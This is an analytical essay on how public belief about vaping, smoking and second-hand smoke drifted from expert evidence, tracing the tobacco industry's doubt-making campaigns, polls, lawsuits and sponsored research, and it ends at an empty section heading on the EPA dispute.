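### Why so many people think vaping is as bad as smoking

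Public opinion has moved away from the experts' estimates. In repeated surveys of adults in England who smoke, the share who thought e-cigarettes less harmful than cigarettes fell from 44 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2023, while the share who thought them more harmful rose from 11 to 23 per cent. In the United States, the government's Health Information National Trends Survey found that the share of adults who thought e-cigarettes more harmful rose from 7 per cent in 2018 to 28 per cent in 2020, when only 11 per cent thought them less harmful.

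The gap for vaping is easier to interpret than the one for nuclear power, because surveys ask people to compare vaping with smoking and experts have made the same comparison. Most people say that vaping is at least as dangerous as smoking. Hardly any specialists who study the question agree, although the exact ratio of the risks is uncertain.

An outbreak of lung injuries in the United States explains part of the change. By February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recorded 2,807 people who were hospitalised or died, including 68 who died. About four-fifths of the patients who gave information had used products containing THC, the main active drug in cannabis. Investigators found vitamin E acetate, an additive in illicit THC cartridges, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and from none of 99 healthy people. Ordinary nicotine e-cigarettes were probably not the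 main cause, though about 14 per cent of patients reported using only those.

The word "vaping" covers both e-cigarettes and cannabis cartridges, so people took a danger of illegal cannabis cartridges to be a danger of e-cigarettes in general. The CDC contributed to this by advising people to consider avoiding all e-cigarettes while it looked for the cause. That advice was sensible in the first weeks, and the agency narrowed it in January 2020. English smokers' opinion of e-cigarettes also worsened sharply in late 2019, although the outbreak was almost entirely American. They were reacting to news, as social amplification predicts.

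The outbreak can't explain the whole change in opinion. Americans' views of vaping were already worsening before it, and English smokers became more pessimistic again between 2021 and 2023, when the news was about teenagers using disposable vapes.

Some researchers blame health bodies. In 2021, 15 past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco argued that American policy and news coverage focused so much on protecting young people that adult smokers were missing a chance to quit. The WHO has called e-cigarettes "undoubtedly harmful". This is true as a statement about hazard, but a smoker could easily take it to mean that switching is pointless.

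The WHO and its supporters reply that they must also consider non-smokers. In 2019, 27.5 per cent of American high school students had vaped in the past month. By 2024 the figure had fallen to 7.8 per cent, and warnings may have helped. For most non-smokers, the relevant comparison is between vaping and breathing clean air, so the same warning could be good advice for a 15-year-old and bad advice for a parent who smokes.

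England is a useful test of the claim that official warnings made people misjudge vaping. Its health agencies spent years telling smokers that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, and in 2023 the government announced free vaping kits for up to a million of them. Smokers' beliefs still became less accurate. Official warnings can't be the main cause there, unless smokers were following foreign agencies instead of their own. News coverage seems more likely, but vivid stories, distrust of an industry partly owned by cigarette companies, and confusion between "harmful" and "as harmful" would all produce the same survey answers. The surveys measure what people believe about vaping, but not where they got the idea.

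## What did the cigarette companies' research campaign do to public belief about smoking?

The sources of people's beliefs are easier to trace for smoking than for vaping. Lawsuits forced American cigarette companies to release internal documents that show what they wanted people to believe, and pollsters have asked the public about lung cancer since 1954. Public belief lagged well behind the evidence for more than a decade, according to the polls, although the companies were not the only reason.

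### The evidence by 1953

Between 1922 and 1947, the number of lung cancer deaths recorded each year in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287. To look for the cause, Doll and Hill sent interviewers to 20 London hospitals. Their preliminary report in 1950 covered 709 people with lung cancer, and the study later grew to about 1,500. They compared each patient with someone of the same sex and age group who was in hospital with another disease. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds ratio is (647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27), or about 14, but this is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers.

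The interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer, so they might have questioned those patients more closely about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because 209 patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. The smoking habits recorded for these patients matched those of the other patients without lung cancer, not those of the patients who had it, so biased questioning could not explain the result.

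In the United States, medical student Ernest Wynder became interested in smoking after seeing the autopsy of a lung cancer patient whose widow said he had smoked two packs a day. He persuaded Evarts Graham, an eminent surgeon and heavy smoker, to let him interview patients. Of 605 men with lung cancers other than adenocarcinoma, 51 per cent had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for 20 years, compared with 19 per cent of other male patients. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, puts the relative risk for smokers at 14 in the British study and nearly 7 in the American one, and considers both too high to dismiss as bias.

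Few doctors accepted the finding at first. Thun points out that most doctors and scientists smoked, including Doll and Hill, who had first suspected road tar and car exhaust. Researchers then started large cohort studies, which soon confirmed the link. Burney described one in which people who quit smoking became less likely to develop lung cancer, and those who had stopped for at least ten years benefited most.

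In 1953 Wynder and Graham added an experiment in which they painted tar from machine-smoked cigarettes on the skin of mice for an average of 71 weeks. About half the mice developed tumours. Mouse skin differs from human lung tissue, and the products of burning coal were more potent than tobacco tar when painted on mice. But the experiment made it harder to dismiss the case against cigarettes as merely statistical.

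### The "Frank Statement"

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hill persuaded them to fund science and use it to create doubt rather than shun it. A 1953 document from the firm's files described the task as "how to free millions of Americans from the guilty fear" that would trouble them whenever they lit a cigarette. The firm treated the public's fear of smoking as excessive and set out to reduce it.

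On 4 January 1954 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It appeared in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also said distinguished authorities saw no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, but some of those authorities had said the theory might have merit and needed more research. The companies promised to cooperate with public health officials and to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

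The companies' promise of research may have reassured people more than their denials did. A smoker who doubted a cigarette company's claim that cigarettes were safe could easily believe that scientists were still studying the question. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the companies' lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", though several executives had denied the charge outright. In 1971, for example, the chairman of Philip Morris said on television that he did not believe cigarettes were hazardous.

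### What the Council funded and avoided

The companies chose the members of the Committee's scientific advisory board, which was supposed to be independent. None of the original members was known to think that cigarettes caused disease. Two members received grants from the Committee in every year they served.

The board's first chairman was Clarence Cook Little, a cancer researcher. In 1955 he told the television journalist Edward R. Murrow that if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the Committee would make it public immediately. Five years later, testifying in a lawsuit, he said the Committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer, and he considered such studies a waste of time. He also rejected animal experiments as irrelevant to humans, and the Committee funded no epidemiology. It therefore avoided the kinds of research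 that could have answered the question it had promised to investigate.

In a 1989 survey of scientists with Council grants, only one in six said their research had anything to do with understanding how smoking affects health. The great majority of the Council's scientists believed that smoking caused serious disease, and many were probably doing sound work on other questions. Scientists argued for years over whether to accept such money, and *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (*Science*, 1996) reported both sides. Defenders said that grants without conditions could support good research, especially by young scientists who struggled to get federal money. Critics replied that the industry could use even independent researchers to support its claim that the dangers of smoking were in doubt.

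Company executives themselves doubted the programme's scientific value. In 1970 Philip Morris's director of research wrote that the companies were interested in evidence that they believed denied "the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease". Notes from a 1978 meeting of company officials show they valued the Council mainly for public relations.

Hill and Knowlton handled much of that publicity. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book, quotes Freedman and Cohen's account of a newsletter in which the firm ran items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns". The firm also helped authors produce books with titles like "Smoke Without Fear". The nuns story may well have been true, since some non-smokers do get lung cancer, but readers could not learn from it how much more often smokers get the disease.

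### What company scientists wrote privately

In 1953 Claude Teague, a young chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers on smoking and cancer. He concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. He called the animal tests extensive but inconclusive, though he thought they indicated that tobacco probably contained carcinogens.

His colleague Alan Rodgman wrote in 1956 that it was "now well established" that cigarette smoke contained several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes known carcinogens. He said the company needed a way to remove them. In 1959 he wrote that there was "a distinct possibility" that they would cause cancer in the human respiratory system. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist reported that his group had toured the United States and Canada to meet leading researchers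 inside and outside the industry, and that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.

These documents don't prove that the executives were lying in January 1954. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the lung cancer claims were unfounded and would turn out to be false. Teague's review was cautious, and a director who read it could honestly have said there was no final proof.

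The defence became much weaker within a decade. By the early 1960s Rodgman was calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He wrote in 1962 that Reynolds had left much of its data unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or material that the company might patent. Yet in a 1963 letter, the company told a schoolteacher that medical science had been unable to show that smoking caused any human disease.

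### Fisher's genetic explanation

Ronald Fisher was the doubters' most distinguished supporter. He was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, though he had strong scientific opinions of his own and might have held them without the money. In letters reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he attacked public warnings about cigarettes and wrote that the real menace was "not the mild and soothing weed" but people who set out to create alarm.

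He thought the same genes incline people to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and he tested the first half of this idea with data on twins. Identical twins share all their genes and non-identical twins share about half, so if genes influence smoking, identical twins should have more similar habits. Among male twins in Germany, 12 of 51 identical pairs (24 per cent) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (52 per cent).

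Critics said that identical twins might copy each other's smoking habits. Fisher replied with British data, mostly on women, that included twins who had grown up apart. Smoking habits differed in 4 of the 27 identical pairs raised apart and 5 of the 26 raised together. The samples were small, but they gave him reasonable evidence that genes affect smoking, though none that the same genes cause lung cancer.

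Fisher also pointed to facts that seemed awkward for his opponents. Doll and Hill had found that lung cancer patients were no more likely than others to say that they inhaled. They had suggested that patients might have misunderstood the question, and Fisher fairly complained that a later survey of British doctors, who would have understood it, left it out. He added that lung cancer had increased faster in men than in women, although smoking had increased much more among women. Doll and Hill had already given a likely explanation in their 1950 paper, that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started.

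Cornfield and colleagues calculated that a hidden trait could explain a ninefold risk only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiplied the risk at least ninefold. A trait that only just met both conditions would not be enough. Suppose every smoker has the trait, one non-smoker in nine has it, and it multiplies risk by nine. The smokers' risk is 9 times that of a person without the trait, while the non-smokers' average risk is 1 + 8/9, or 1.89 times. The apparent relative risk from smoking is 9 ÷ 1.89, or about 4.8. To produce a relative risk of 9, a trait equally strong in both respects would have to be about 17.5 times as common among smokers and multiply the risk about 17.5 times.

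*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) applies the same reasoning to Hammond and Horn's cohort study, in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Even if a trait were 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 10.73, smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk of non-smokers after accounting for that trait.

Cornfield and his colleagues also answered the American statistician Joseph Berkson, who had suggested that the cohort studies began with unusually healthy non-smokers. According to Zwahlen, they replied that the difference in death rates between smokers and non-smokers should then have shrunk as the studies went on and the non-smokers' unusual health wore off, but it grew. The statistician Milo Schield says that Fisher, who died in 1962, never replied to their paper.

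Geneticists later found a shared genetic cause of smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher had suggested, but its effect is too small to explain the link between them. Variants in a region of chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, separately, the risk of lung cancer. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) reports that two copies of one such variant, compared with none, multiply the odds of lung cancer by about 1.7 in people who smoke the same amount. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variant would produce an apparent relative risk of only about 1.7.

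The direct comparison between smokers and non-smokers is far more lopsided. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) uses data on pairs of similar people in which one person smoked and the other didn't. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker.

Stolley (1991), in *When Genius Errs*, judged Fisher's analysis of smoking to be flawed despite his great contributions to statistics. Fisher's idea that smokers differ from non-smokers in their constitution nevertheless remained useful to the industry long after Cornfield and colleagues had answered it. In his 1972 memo, Panzer complained that the companies gave the public too few "ready made credible alternatives" to the view that smoking caused lung cancer, and he recommended this idea as one of two.

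### Awareness and belief in the polls

In January 1954, 83 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup said they had recently heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer. Gallup also asked whether people themselves thought cigarette smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and the table shows their answers in selected years. The figures for 1963 and 1964, also from Gallup polls, come from a review by Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*.

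| Date of poll | Yes (%) | No (%) | No opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 41 | 31 | 29 |
| June 1954 | 39 | 29 | 32 |
| June–July 1957 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| July 1958 | 44 | 30 | 26 |
| May 1960 | 50 | 28 | 21 |
| July 1963 | 53 | 22 | 25 |
| March 1964 | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| July 1969 | 70 | 11 | 18 |
| April 1972 | 70 | 13 | 17 |
| August 1977 | 81 | 11 | 9 |
| July 1990 | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| September 1999 | 92 | 6 | 2 |

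The reported figures vary slightly between sources. Duch and colleagues give 82 per cent for awareness and 39 per cent for belief in January 1954, and Gallup's publications give both 64 and 70 per cent for belief in 1969. These differences don't affect the overall pattern.

Between January and June 1954, the share of Americans who had heard reports linking smoking to cancer rose to 90 per cent, but the share who believed in the link stayed at about 40 per cent. At least about half of all adults had therefore heard the reports without accepting them. Three years later, 77 per cent had heard of an American Cancer Society report on smoking, a figure that George Gallup called phenomenal, and belief reached 50 per cent. A year after that, it had fallen to 44 per cent.

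A smoker who thought the question was still open could put off quitting, so the companies didn't need to convince people that cigarettes were safe. A quarter of Americans still had no opinion in 1963, nine years after the companies had promised to find the answer.

People may also have meant something mild when they called smoking harmful. In 1949, 60 per cent of Americans said it was harmful, but Gallup's follow-up questions that year and in 1954 suggest that they were thinking of less serious harm than people do today. In a 1959 poll for Philip Morris, Elmo Roper and Associates found that many smokers thought cigarettes were "bad for you" but were mostly concerned about throat irritation.

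### Filters and "light" cigarettes

The companies publicly denied that smoking caused cancer while selling filtered and low-tar cigarettes to people who were worried about it. Filters helped make smoke seem milder. Low-tar brands had tiny holes in the filter that let in air, so a testing machine drew in less tar. But smokers could take in much more tar than the machine did by covering the holes with their fingers or lips, puffing harder or smoking more cigarettes.

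Cummings, Hyland and colleagues (2004), in *Are smokers adequately informed about the health risks of smoking*, reported a 2001 telephone survey of 1,046 American smokers. Of these, 94 per cent said they were adequately informed about the health risks. On eight questions about filters and low-tar cigarettes, however, 65 per cent of the answers were wrong or "don't know". Only 35 per cent knew that filters had not made cigarettes less dangerous. Only 12 per cent knew that a light cigarette could deliver as much tar as a regular one, although more than half of those surveyed smoked light or ultralight brands.

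The 65 per cent figure overstates how many smokers held false beliefs, since it counts people who said they did not know. Some other questions in the survey were also a poor test of whether people understood the danger. Few people know that cigarette smoke contains lead, and a smoker who doesn't may still understand that smoking kills. But the question about whether filters had made cigarettes safer was fair, and most smokers got it wrong.

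In 2001, one in three smokers did not reject the statement that cigarettes had still not been proved to cause cancer. Philip Morris did not acknowledge a scientific consensus that they do until October 1999, and a few months later it told the US financial regulator that this was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

Advertising probably explains more of the confusion about filters than the Council's research does. For decades the companies promoted filters with words such as "light" and "mild", and smokers came to believe the risk was lower. People who have switched to light cigarettes also have a reason to believe they are safer. Smokers of ultralight brands were among the least well informed in the survey, but because it was taken at one time, it can't show whether false beliefs led them to those brands or the brands encouraged the beliefs.

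### What else could have held back belief

The polls can't show what Americans would have believed without the companies' campaign. Gallup ran its first poll on the cause of lung cancer between 9 and 14 January 1954, days after the "Frank Statement" appeared, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. Duch and colleagues describe how opinion changed but don't try to estimate the effect of any one cause.

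Some of the doubt existed before the campaign. Doctors and cancer researchers resisted the 1950 studies before the companies had organised a response. Smoking was so common that it seemed normal, and smokers had a reason to hope the researchers were wrong. The studies were also the first large ones to use an unfamiliar design, so some caution in the early 1950s was reasonable.

Canada offers a rough comparison, since the "Frank Statement" was an American advertisement. According to Duch and colleagues, 89 per cent of Canadians had heard of the reports about lung cancer by May 1954, and about 38 per cent believed that smoking was one of the causes, after an adjustment for people who gave qualified answers. The American figures were almost the same. In the summer of 1963, 54 per cent of Canadians and 53 per cent of Americans believed it. If the advertisement had greatly changed opinion, Americans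 should have been more doubtful than Canadians. But Canadians followed American news, which carried the companies' denials, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the campaign as a whole.

The clearest jump in American belief came after the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, published an expert committee's review of the evidence in January 1964. Belief rose from 53 per cent in July 1963 to 62 per cent in March 1964, far more than sampling error would explain. Nothing else in the 1950s and 1960s produced a lasting change of that size so quickly. This supports the idea that many people had been waiting for an authority to settle the question. The campaign gave them a reason to wait, though the government might have taken almost as long to publish a review without it.

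Panzer wrote in his memo that the industry's strategy had succeeded in lawsuits and politics but was quickly failing as public relations. By then 70 per cent of Americans believed that smoking caused lung cancer. The first warning that Congress required on cigarette packets, under a 1965 law, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and packets carried that wording until 1970. The campaign may have had more effect by giving politicians and juries a reason to treat the science as unsettled than by persuading smokers directly. However, politicians from tobacco-growing states had their own reasons for going slowly, and Panzer's memo is not neutral evidence because he was a lobbyist describing his own organisation's success.

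Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, writes that as the industry's attack on the science became harder to sustain in the late 1970s, it shifted to arguing for smokers' freedom, often through apparently independent spokespeople. If that is right, the effort to create doubt about lung cancer had already lost most of its value in persuading the public.

Belief also had little immediate effect on smoking. Between 1954 and 1972 the share of Americans who accepted that smoking caused lung cancer rose by 29 points, but the share who smoked fell only from 45 to 43 per cent. Smoking might have increased without the health reports, so they may have had more effect than these figures suggest. Addiction is the obvious explanation for why so many people kept smoking. In Gallup's 1999 poll, 76 per cent of smokers said they wanted to give up, 65 per cent had made a serious attempt,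 and only 13 per cent would take up smoking if they could live their lives over again.

Blizzard (2004), in the Gallup article *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, notes that the long decline in smoking began soon after the 1971 ban on radio and television advertising for cigarettes. The share of Americans who smoked fell from 43 per cent in 1972 to 27 per cent in 1989. Blizzard argues that restrictions on where companies could advertise and where people could smoke may have done more than education. The timing fits, but national trends alone cannot separate these causes, because airlines introduced non-smoking sections, states began to restrict smoking in public places, and belief in the danger was still rising during the same years.

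The companies' research campaign probably prolonged public doubt, especially between 1954 and 1964, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. There is stronger evidence that their marketing created false beliefs about filters and light cigarettes, because those beliefs match what the companies advertised and lasted long after most people had accepted that smoking causes cancer.

### The 1998 settlement and the 2006 judgment

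In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue the cigarette companies for the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Other states followed. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states and five US territories $206 billion, close the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, accept limits on advertising, and put internal documents online. Because the companies settled, no court decided in those cases whether they had deceived the public.

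The federal government filed its own lawsuit in September 1999. In a Gallup poll that week, 51 per cent of Americans supported the government and 42 per cent agreed with the companies that the case had no merit. But 55 per cent still blamed smokers mostly or completely for their own illnesses, while 30 per cent blamed the companies.

The US government sued the cigarette companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written to fight organised crime that also covers long-running fraud by businesses. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She found that they had falsely denied the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke, broken their promise to pay for independent research into smoking and health, and sold light cigarettes as less harmful when they knew otherwise. An appeals court upheld most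 of the ruling in 2009.

Judge Kessler had to decide whether the companies had schemed to deceive people, not how many people they had deceived. Her ruling is therefore strong evidence about the companies' conduct, but it doesn't measure how that conduct affected public belief.

Instead she banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish statements correcting their past claims. After years of argument over the wording, the first statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017. More than nine in ten Americans had accepted the link with lung cancer well before then, so the statements probably contained more new information about light cigarettes than about lung cancer.

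## How did the industry argue that fear of second-hand smoke was exaggerated?

Non-smokers who feared second-hand smoke threatened cigarette sales. They wanted smoke-free offices, trains and restaurants, and smokers buy fewer cigarettes under such rules. The cigarette companies replied that this fear went beyond the evidence. Their argument was stronger than their defence of smoking itself, because the harm to each non-smoker is small and hard to measure.

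### The evidence the companies faced

The Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published the first influential study of second-hand smoke in 1981. He had followed 91,540 non-smoking wives for 14 years and found that the wives of heavy smokers were the most likely to die of lung cancer. In 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Research Council each concluded that second-hand smoke caused disease.

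In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed second-hand smoke as a Group A carcinogen, its category for substances known to cause cancer in humans. As with the WHO's category for processed meat, the label describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. The EPA pooled the American studies and found a modest relative risk of lung cancer, 1.19, for non-smoking women married to smokers. It attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers to second-hand smoke.

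The largest European study, *Multicenter case-control study of exposure to environmental tobacco smoke and lung cancer*, came out six years later, in 1998. Researchers coordinated by the WHO's cancer agency interviewed 650 lung cancer patients and 1,542 other people in seven countries, none of whom had smoked more than 400 cigarettes in their lives. The odds of lung cancer were 16 per cent higher for people whose husband or wife smoked, and 17 per cent higher for people exposed at work. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for spouses ran from 7 per cent lower odds to 44 per cent higher, so the data were also compatible with no effect.

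### Why such a small effect is hard to establish

One difficulty is that the European study was too small to rule out chance. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the study would have needed to be a little more than twice as large for the confidence interval around a 16 per cent increase in risk to exclude no effect. Paul Brennan of the WHO's cancer agency and his colleagues later analysed 1,263 non-smoking patients, almost twice as many. According to HealthDay's *Passive smoking can kill nonsmokers*, they found an 18 per cent higher risk for people with a smoking spouse, and 23 per cent for those who had lived with one for more than 30 years. For exposure at work, the increase was 13 per cent overall and 25 per cent after more than 21 years. This rise with longer exposure is better evidence of a cause than a single average.

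A larger sample does not remove bias, however. In the European study, people exposed to smoke as children had 22 per cent lower odds of lung cancer, and the confidence interval excluded 1. Few people think that childhood exposure to smoke protects against lung cancer. If chance or bias could produce a false decrease of 22 per cent, it could also produce a false increase of 16 per cent.

The companies' favourite explanation was that some smokers lie. A woman who smokes is more likely than other women to have a husband who smokes, so if some smokers tell researchers they have never smoked, the "non-smoking" wives of smokers will include more of them. Suppose that second-hand smoke is harmless, that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10, and that secret smokers make up 3 per cent of the supposedly non-smoking wives of smokers and 1 per cent of the wives of non-smokers. The formula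 that Cornfield and colleagues used against Fisher then gives an apparent relative risk of

(1 + 0.03 × 9) / (1 + 0.01 × 9) = 1.17.

So a few liars could produce the whole European result.

Exposure is also difficult to measure. Tweedie and Mengersen (1992), in *Lung cancer and passive smoking*, noted that studies based on cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, usually gave much lower risk estimates than studies that asked people whether their spouses smoked. They found that the two methods agreed closely once they used all the current studies and corrected for smokers who said they did not smoke. The critics were therefore right that some early estimates were too high.

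The low dose is also a reason to expect a small effect. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, wrote that for lung cancer, second-hand smoke was estimated to be equivalent to smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. Burney's figures gave people who smoked more than 25 a day about 24 times a non-smoker's risk. If the extra risk is proportional to the dose, a fifth of a cigarette a day should raise a non-smoker's risk by at most about 18 per cent. This closely matches the epidemiology, but the agreement may be partly circular if the estimate of a fifth came from lung cancer rates.

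### What the pooled evidence shows now

In *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, Flor, Anderson and colleagues (2024) combined 104 studies of lung cancer and estimated a relative risk of 1.37. The confidence interval is 1.30 to 1.45 if all the studies measure the same effect, but 0.94 to 1.99 after allowing for how much their results differ. For heart disease they estimated a relative risk of 1.26, and even the wider interval, 1.05 to 1.52, excluded 1. They rated the evidence for both diseases as weak, two stars out of five, but concluded that second-hand smoke is harmful, partly because all nine diseases they examined were more common among exposed people.

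The best version of the industry's case is a review that tobacco companies sponsored. In *Environmental tobacco smoke exposure and lung cancer*, Lee, Fry and colleagues (2016) pooled 93 estimates for women whose husbands smoked and found a relative risk of 1.22. Adjusting for the women's education and how much fruit, vegetables and fat they ate reduced it to 1.14. Correcting for smokers who denied smoking reduced it further to 1.08 (confidence interval 0.999 to 1.16). They concluded that these two sources of error could explain most or all of the association.

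That conclusion depends on assumptions about how many people lie about having smoked. Lee and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of women who had ever smoked denied it in Asian studies, and 2.5 per cent in studies elsewhere. Even after this adjustment, a significant 18 per cent increase in lung cancer risk remained in Asia, while the estimated relative risk elsewhere fell to 0.96. Their result is compatible with no effect on lung cancer, but also with an increase close to the EPA's estimate.

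Secret smokers could account for very little of the 26 per cent increase in heart disease risk, though differences in diet or income could still account for some of it. Smoking multiplies the risk of heart disease by perhaps two to four, much less than it does for lung cancer. With a threefold risk and the same proportions of secret smokers as before, the apparent risk would rise by only 4 per cent.

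Recent estimates of lung cancer risk still vary. *Indoor Air Pollution and Lung Cancer Risk* reports a pooled odds ratio of 1.97 from ten case-control studies but only 1.44 from four cohort studies. The case-control figure may be higher partly because patients remember exposure better than healthy people do. *Lung cancer in never-smoking females* describes an American cohort of 76,304 women in which second-hand smoke did not significantly raise the risk overall, although women who had lived with it for 30 years or more had a relative risk of 1.61, which was borderline significant. Most specialists accept that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, based on both the epidemiology and the fact that the smoke contains the same carcinogens that smokers inhale.

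A small relative risk can cause many deaths if the exposure and the disease are both common. When a share P of the population is exposed, the fraction of cases due to the exposure is

P(RR − 1) / (1 + P(RR − 1)).

If a third of people are exposed to second-hand smoke and the relative risk of heart disease is 1.26, second-hand smoke causes 8 per cent of all heart disease. *Global, regional, and national prevalence of second-hand smoke and attributable disease burden* (Flor, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used calculations of this kind to estimate that 2.71 billion people were exposed in 2023 and that 1.66 million died as a result. The calculation treats everyone who lives with a daily smoker as exposed, and uses the narrower confidence intervals that ignore disagreement between studies. The number of deaths is therefore less certain than the published range of 1.33 to 2.07 million suggests.

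### Paying for contrary evidence

The companies had settled on their answer before most of this evidence existed. In 1978 the polling firm Roper advised the Tobacco Institute that the long-term remedy for public concern was to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes this advice and notes from a 1988 meeting in London, where Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists around the world, organised with American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive". Looking for favourable evidence is not dishonest, and nobody in 1978 could have been sure what researchers would find. The 1988 notes are more damaging because they describe a plan to prolong the controversy rather than resolve it.

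In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research to fund research on indoor smoke, as the Council for Tobacco Research had done on smoking. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects that outside scientists had reviewed, and 70 per cent of those projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded another $4.0 million to projects that a board of tobacco executives had chosen, and almost two-thirds of those were about second-hand smoke. Most measured how much smoke people breathed in, not whether it made them ill.

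This division let the companies support respectable science while keeping control of the research that mattered to regulators. Six of the Center's researchers testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. One study available to them had concluded that good ventilation kept the air clean where people smoked moderately, but a congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in it. The Center closed under the 1998 settlement, but in 2000 Philip Morris started a research programme with a similar structure.

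To support their argument about smokers who lie about smoking, the companies also paid for a study of Japanese couples to challenge Hirayama. Their law firm, Covington and Burling, managed it. The resulting 1995 paper named only one author, Peter Lee, an industry consultant who was later lead author of the 2016 review. The paper acknowledged tobacco company funding but did not mention the lawyers' role. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese researchers, had kept the original data and did not know that Lee had published. When Yano analysed the full data in 2005, the paper's conclusion no longer held. His analysis weakens one of the industry's main pieces of evidence about how often smokers lie, but it does not refute the 2016 review, which anyone can check against published studies.

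### The 16 Cities Study

In 1994 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, proposed strict limits on smoking at work. Its risk estimate relied mostly on studies of married couples and assumed that people breathed in at least as much smoke at work as at home. No one had good measurements to support that assumption. The Center for Indoor Air Research spent more than $1.6 million on a study that measured this exposure and was designed to oppose the OSHA rule.

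*The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) reconstructs the study's history from company documents. Researchers recruited 1,564 non-smokers, who wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the day, and noted how many cigarettes people smoked near them. Roger Jenkins, a chemist at the government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, presented the results to OSHA and was the lead author of the 1996 paper. But R. J. Reynolds scientists had designed the study, run the fieldwork and analysed the samples. The paper thanked them without listing them as authors. According to an internal Reynolds memo, one of them had missed his "rightful recognition" because of the political beliefs of some sponsors.

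Jenkins told OSHA that exposure was two to four times as high in smoking homes as in smoking workplaces. The numbers were real, but the label "smoking workplace" was misleading because more than half of these workplaces allowed smoking only in designated areas, and in many of them the volunteers saw nobody smoke all day. The median nicotine level was 0.575 micrograms per cubic metre where smoking was unrestricted and 0.088 where it was restricted, so combining the two groups made offices with unrestricted smoking look much cleaner than they were. Jenkins did not give OSHA the cigarette counts from the volunteers' diaries, saying he doubted their value, but in 1999 he published a paper based on them.

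Barnes and colleagues also argue that the study addressed the wrong question. A regulator deciding whether to ban smoking at work needs to know how much less smoke workers would breathe under a ban, regardless of their exposure at home. The study's data can be used to estimate this. Among people who lived with a smoker, those who also worked around smoke had about twice the total exposure of those who did not. Among people with smoke-free homes, the difference was more than tenfold. People exposed only at work breathed in about half as much smoke over a day as people exposed only at home. That is roughly what we would expect if the air were similar in both places, since the volunteers spent 8 hours at work and 16 elsewhere.

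Barnes and colleagues are tobacco-control researchers with their own views, but their reanalysis uses Jenkins's published figures and is easy to check. Jenkins's study had some scientific value. It was among the largest ever to measure workers' exposure, and Jenkins later used its data to show that smoke-free workplaces remove most of that exposure.

The companies' lawyers also wanted to use the study against flight attendants who had sued over smoke in aircraft cabins. In a private hearing in 1997, Jenkins described Reynolds's role in the study, and the judge barred him from testifying about it because that role cast doubt on its reliability. OSHA withdrew its proposal in 2001. The companies had fought the proposal in many ways, so nobody can say how much the 16 Cities Study contributed to its withdrawal.

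### The dispute over the EPA's assessment

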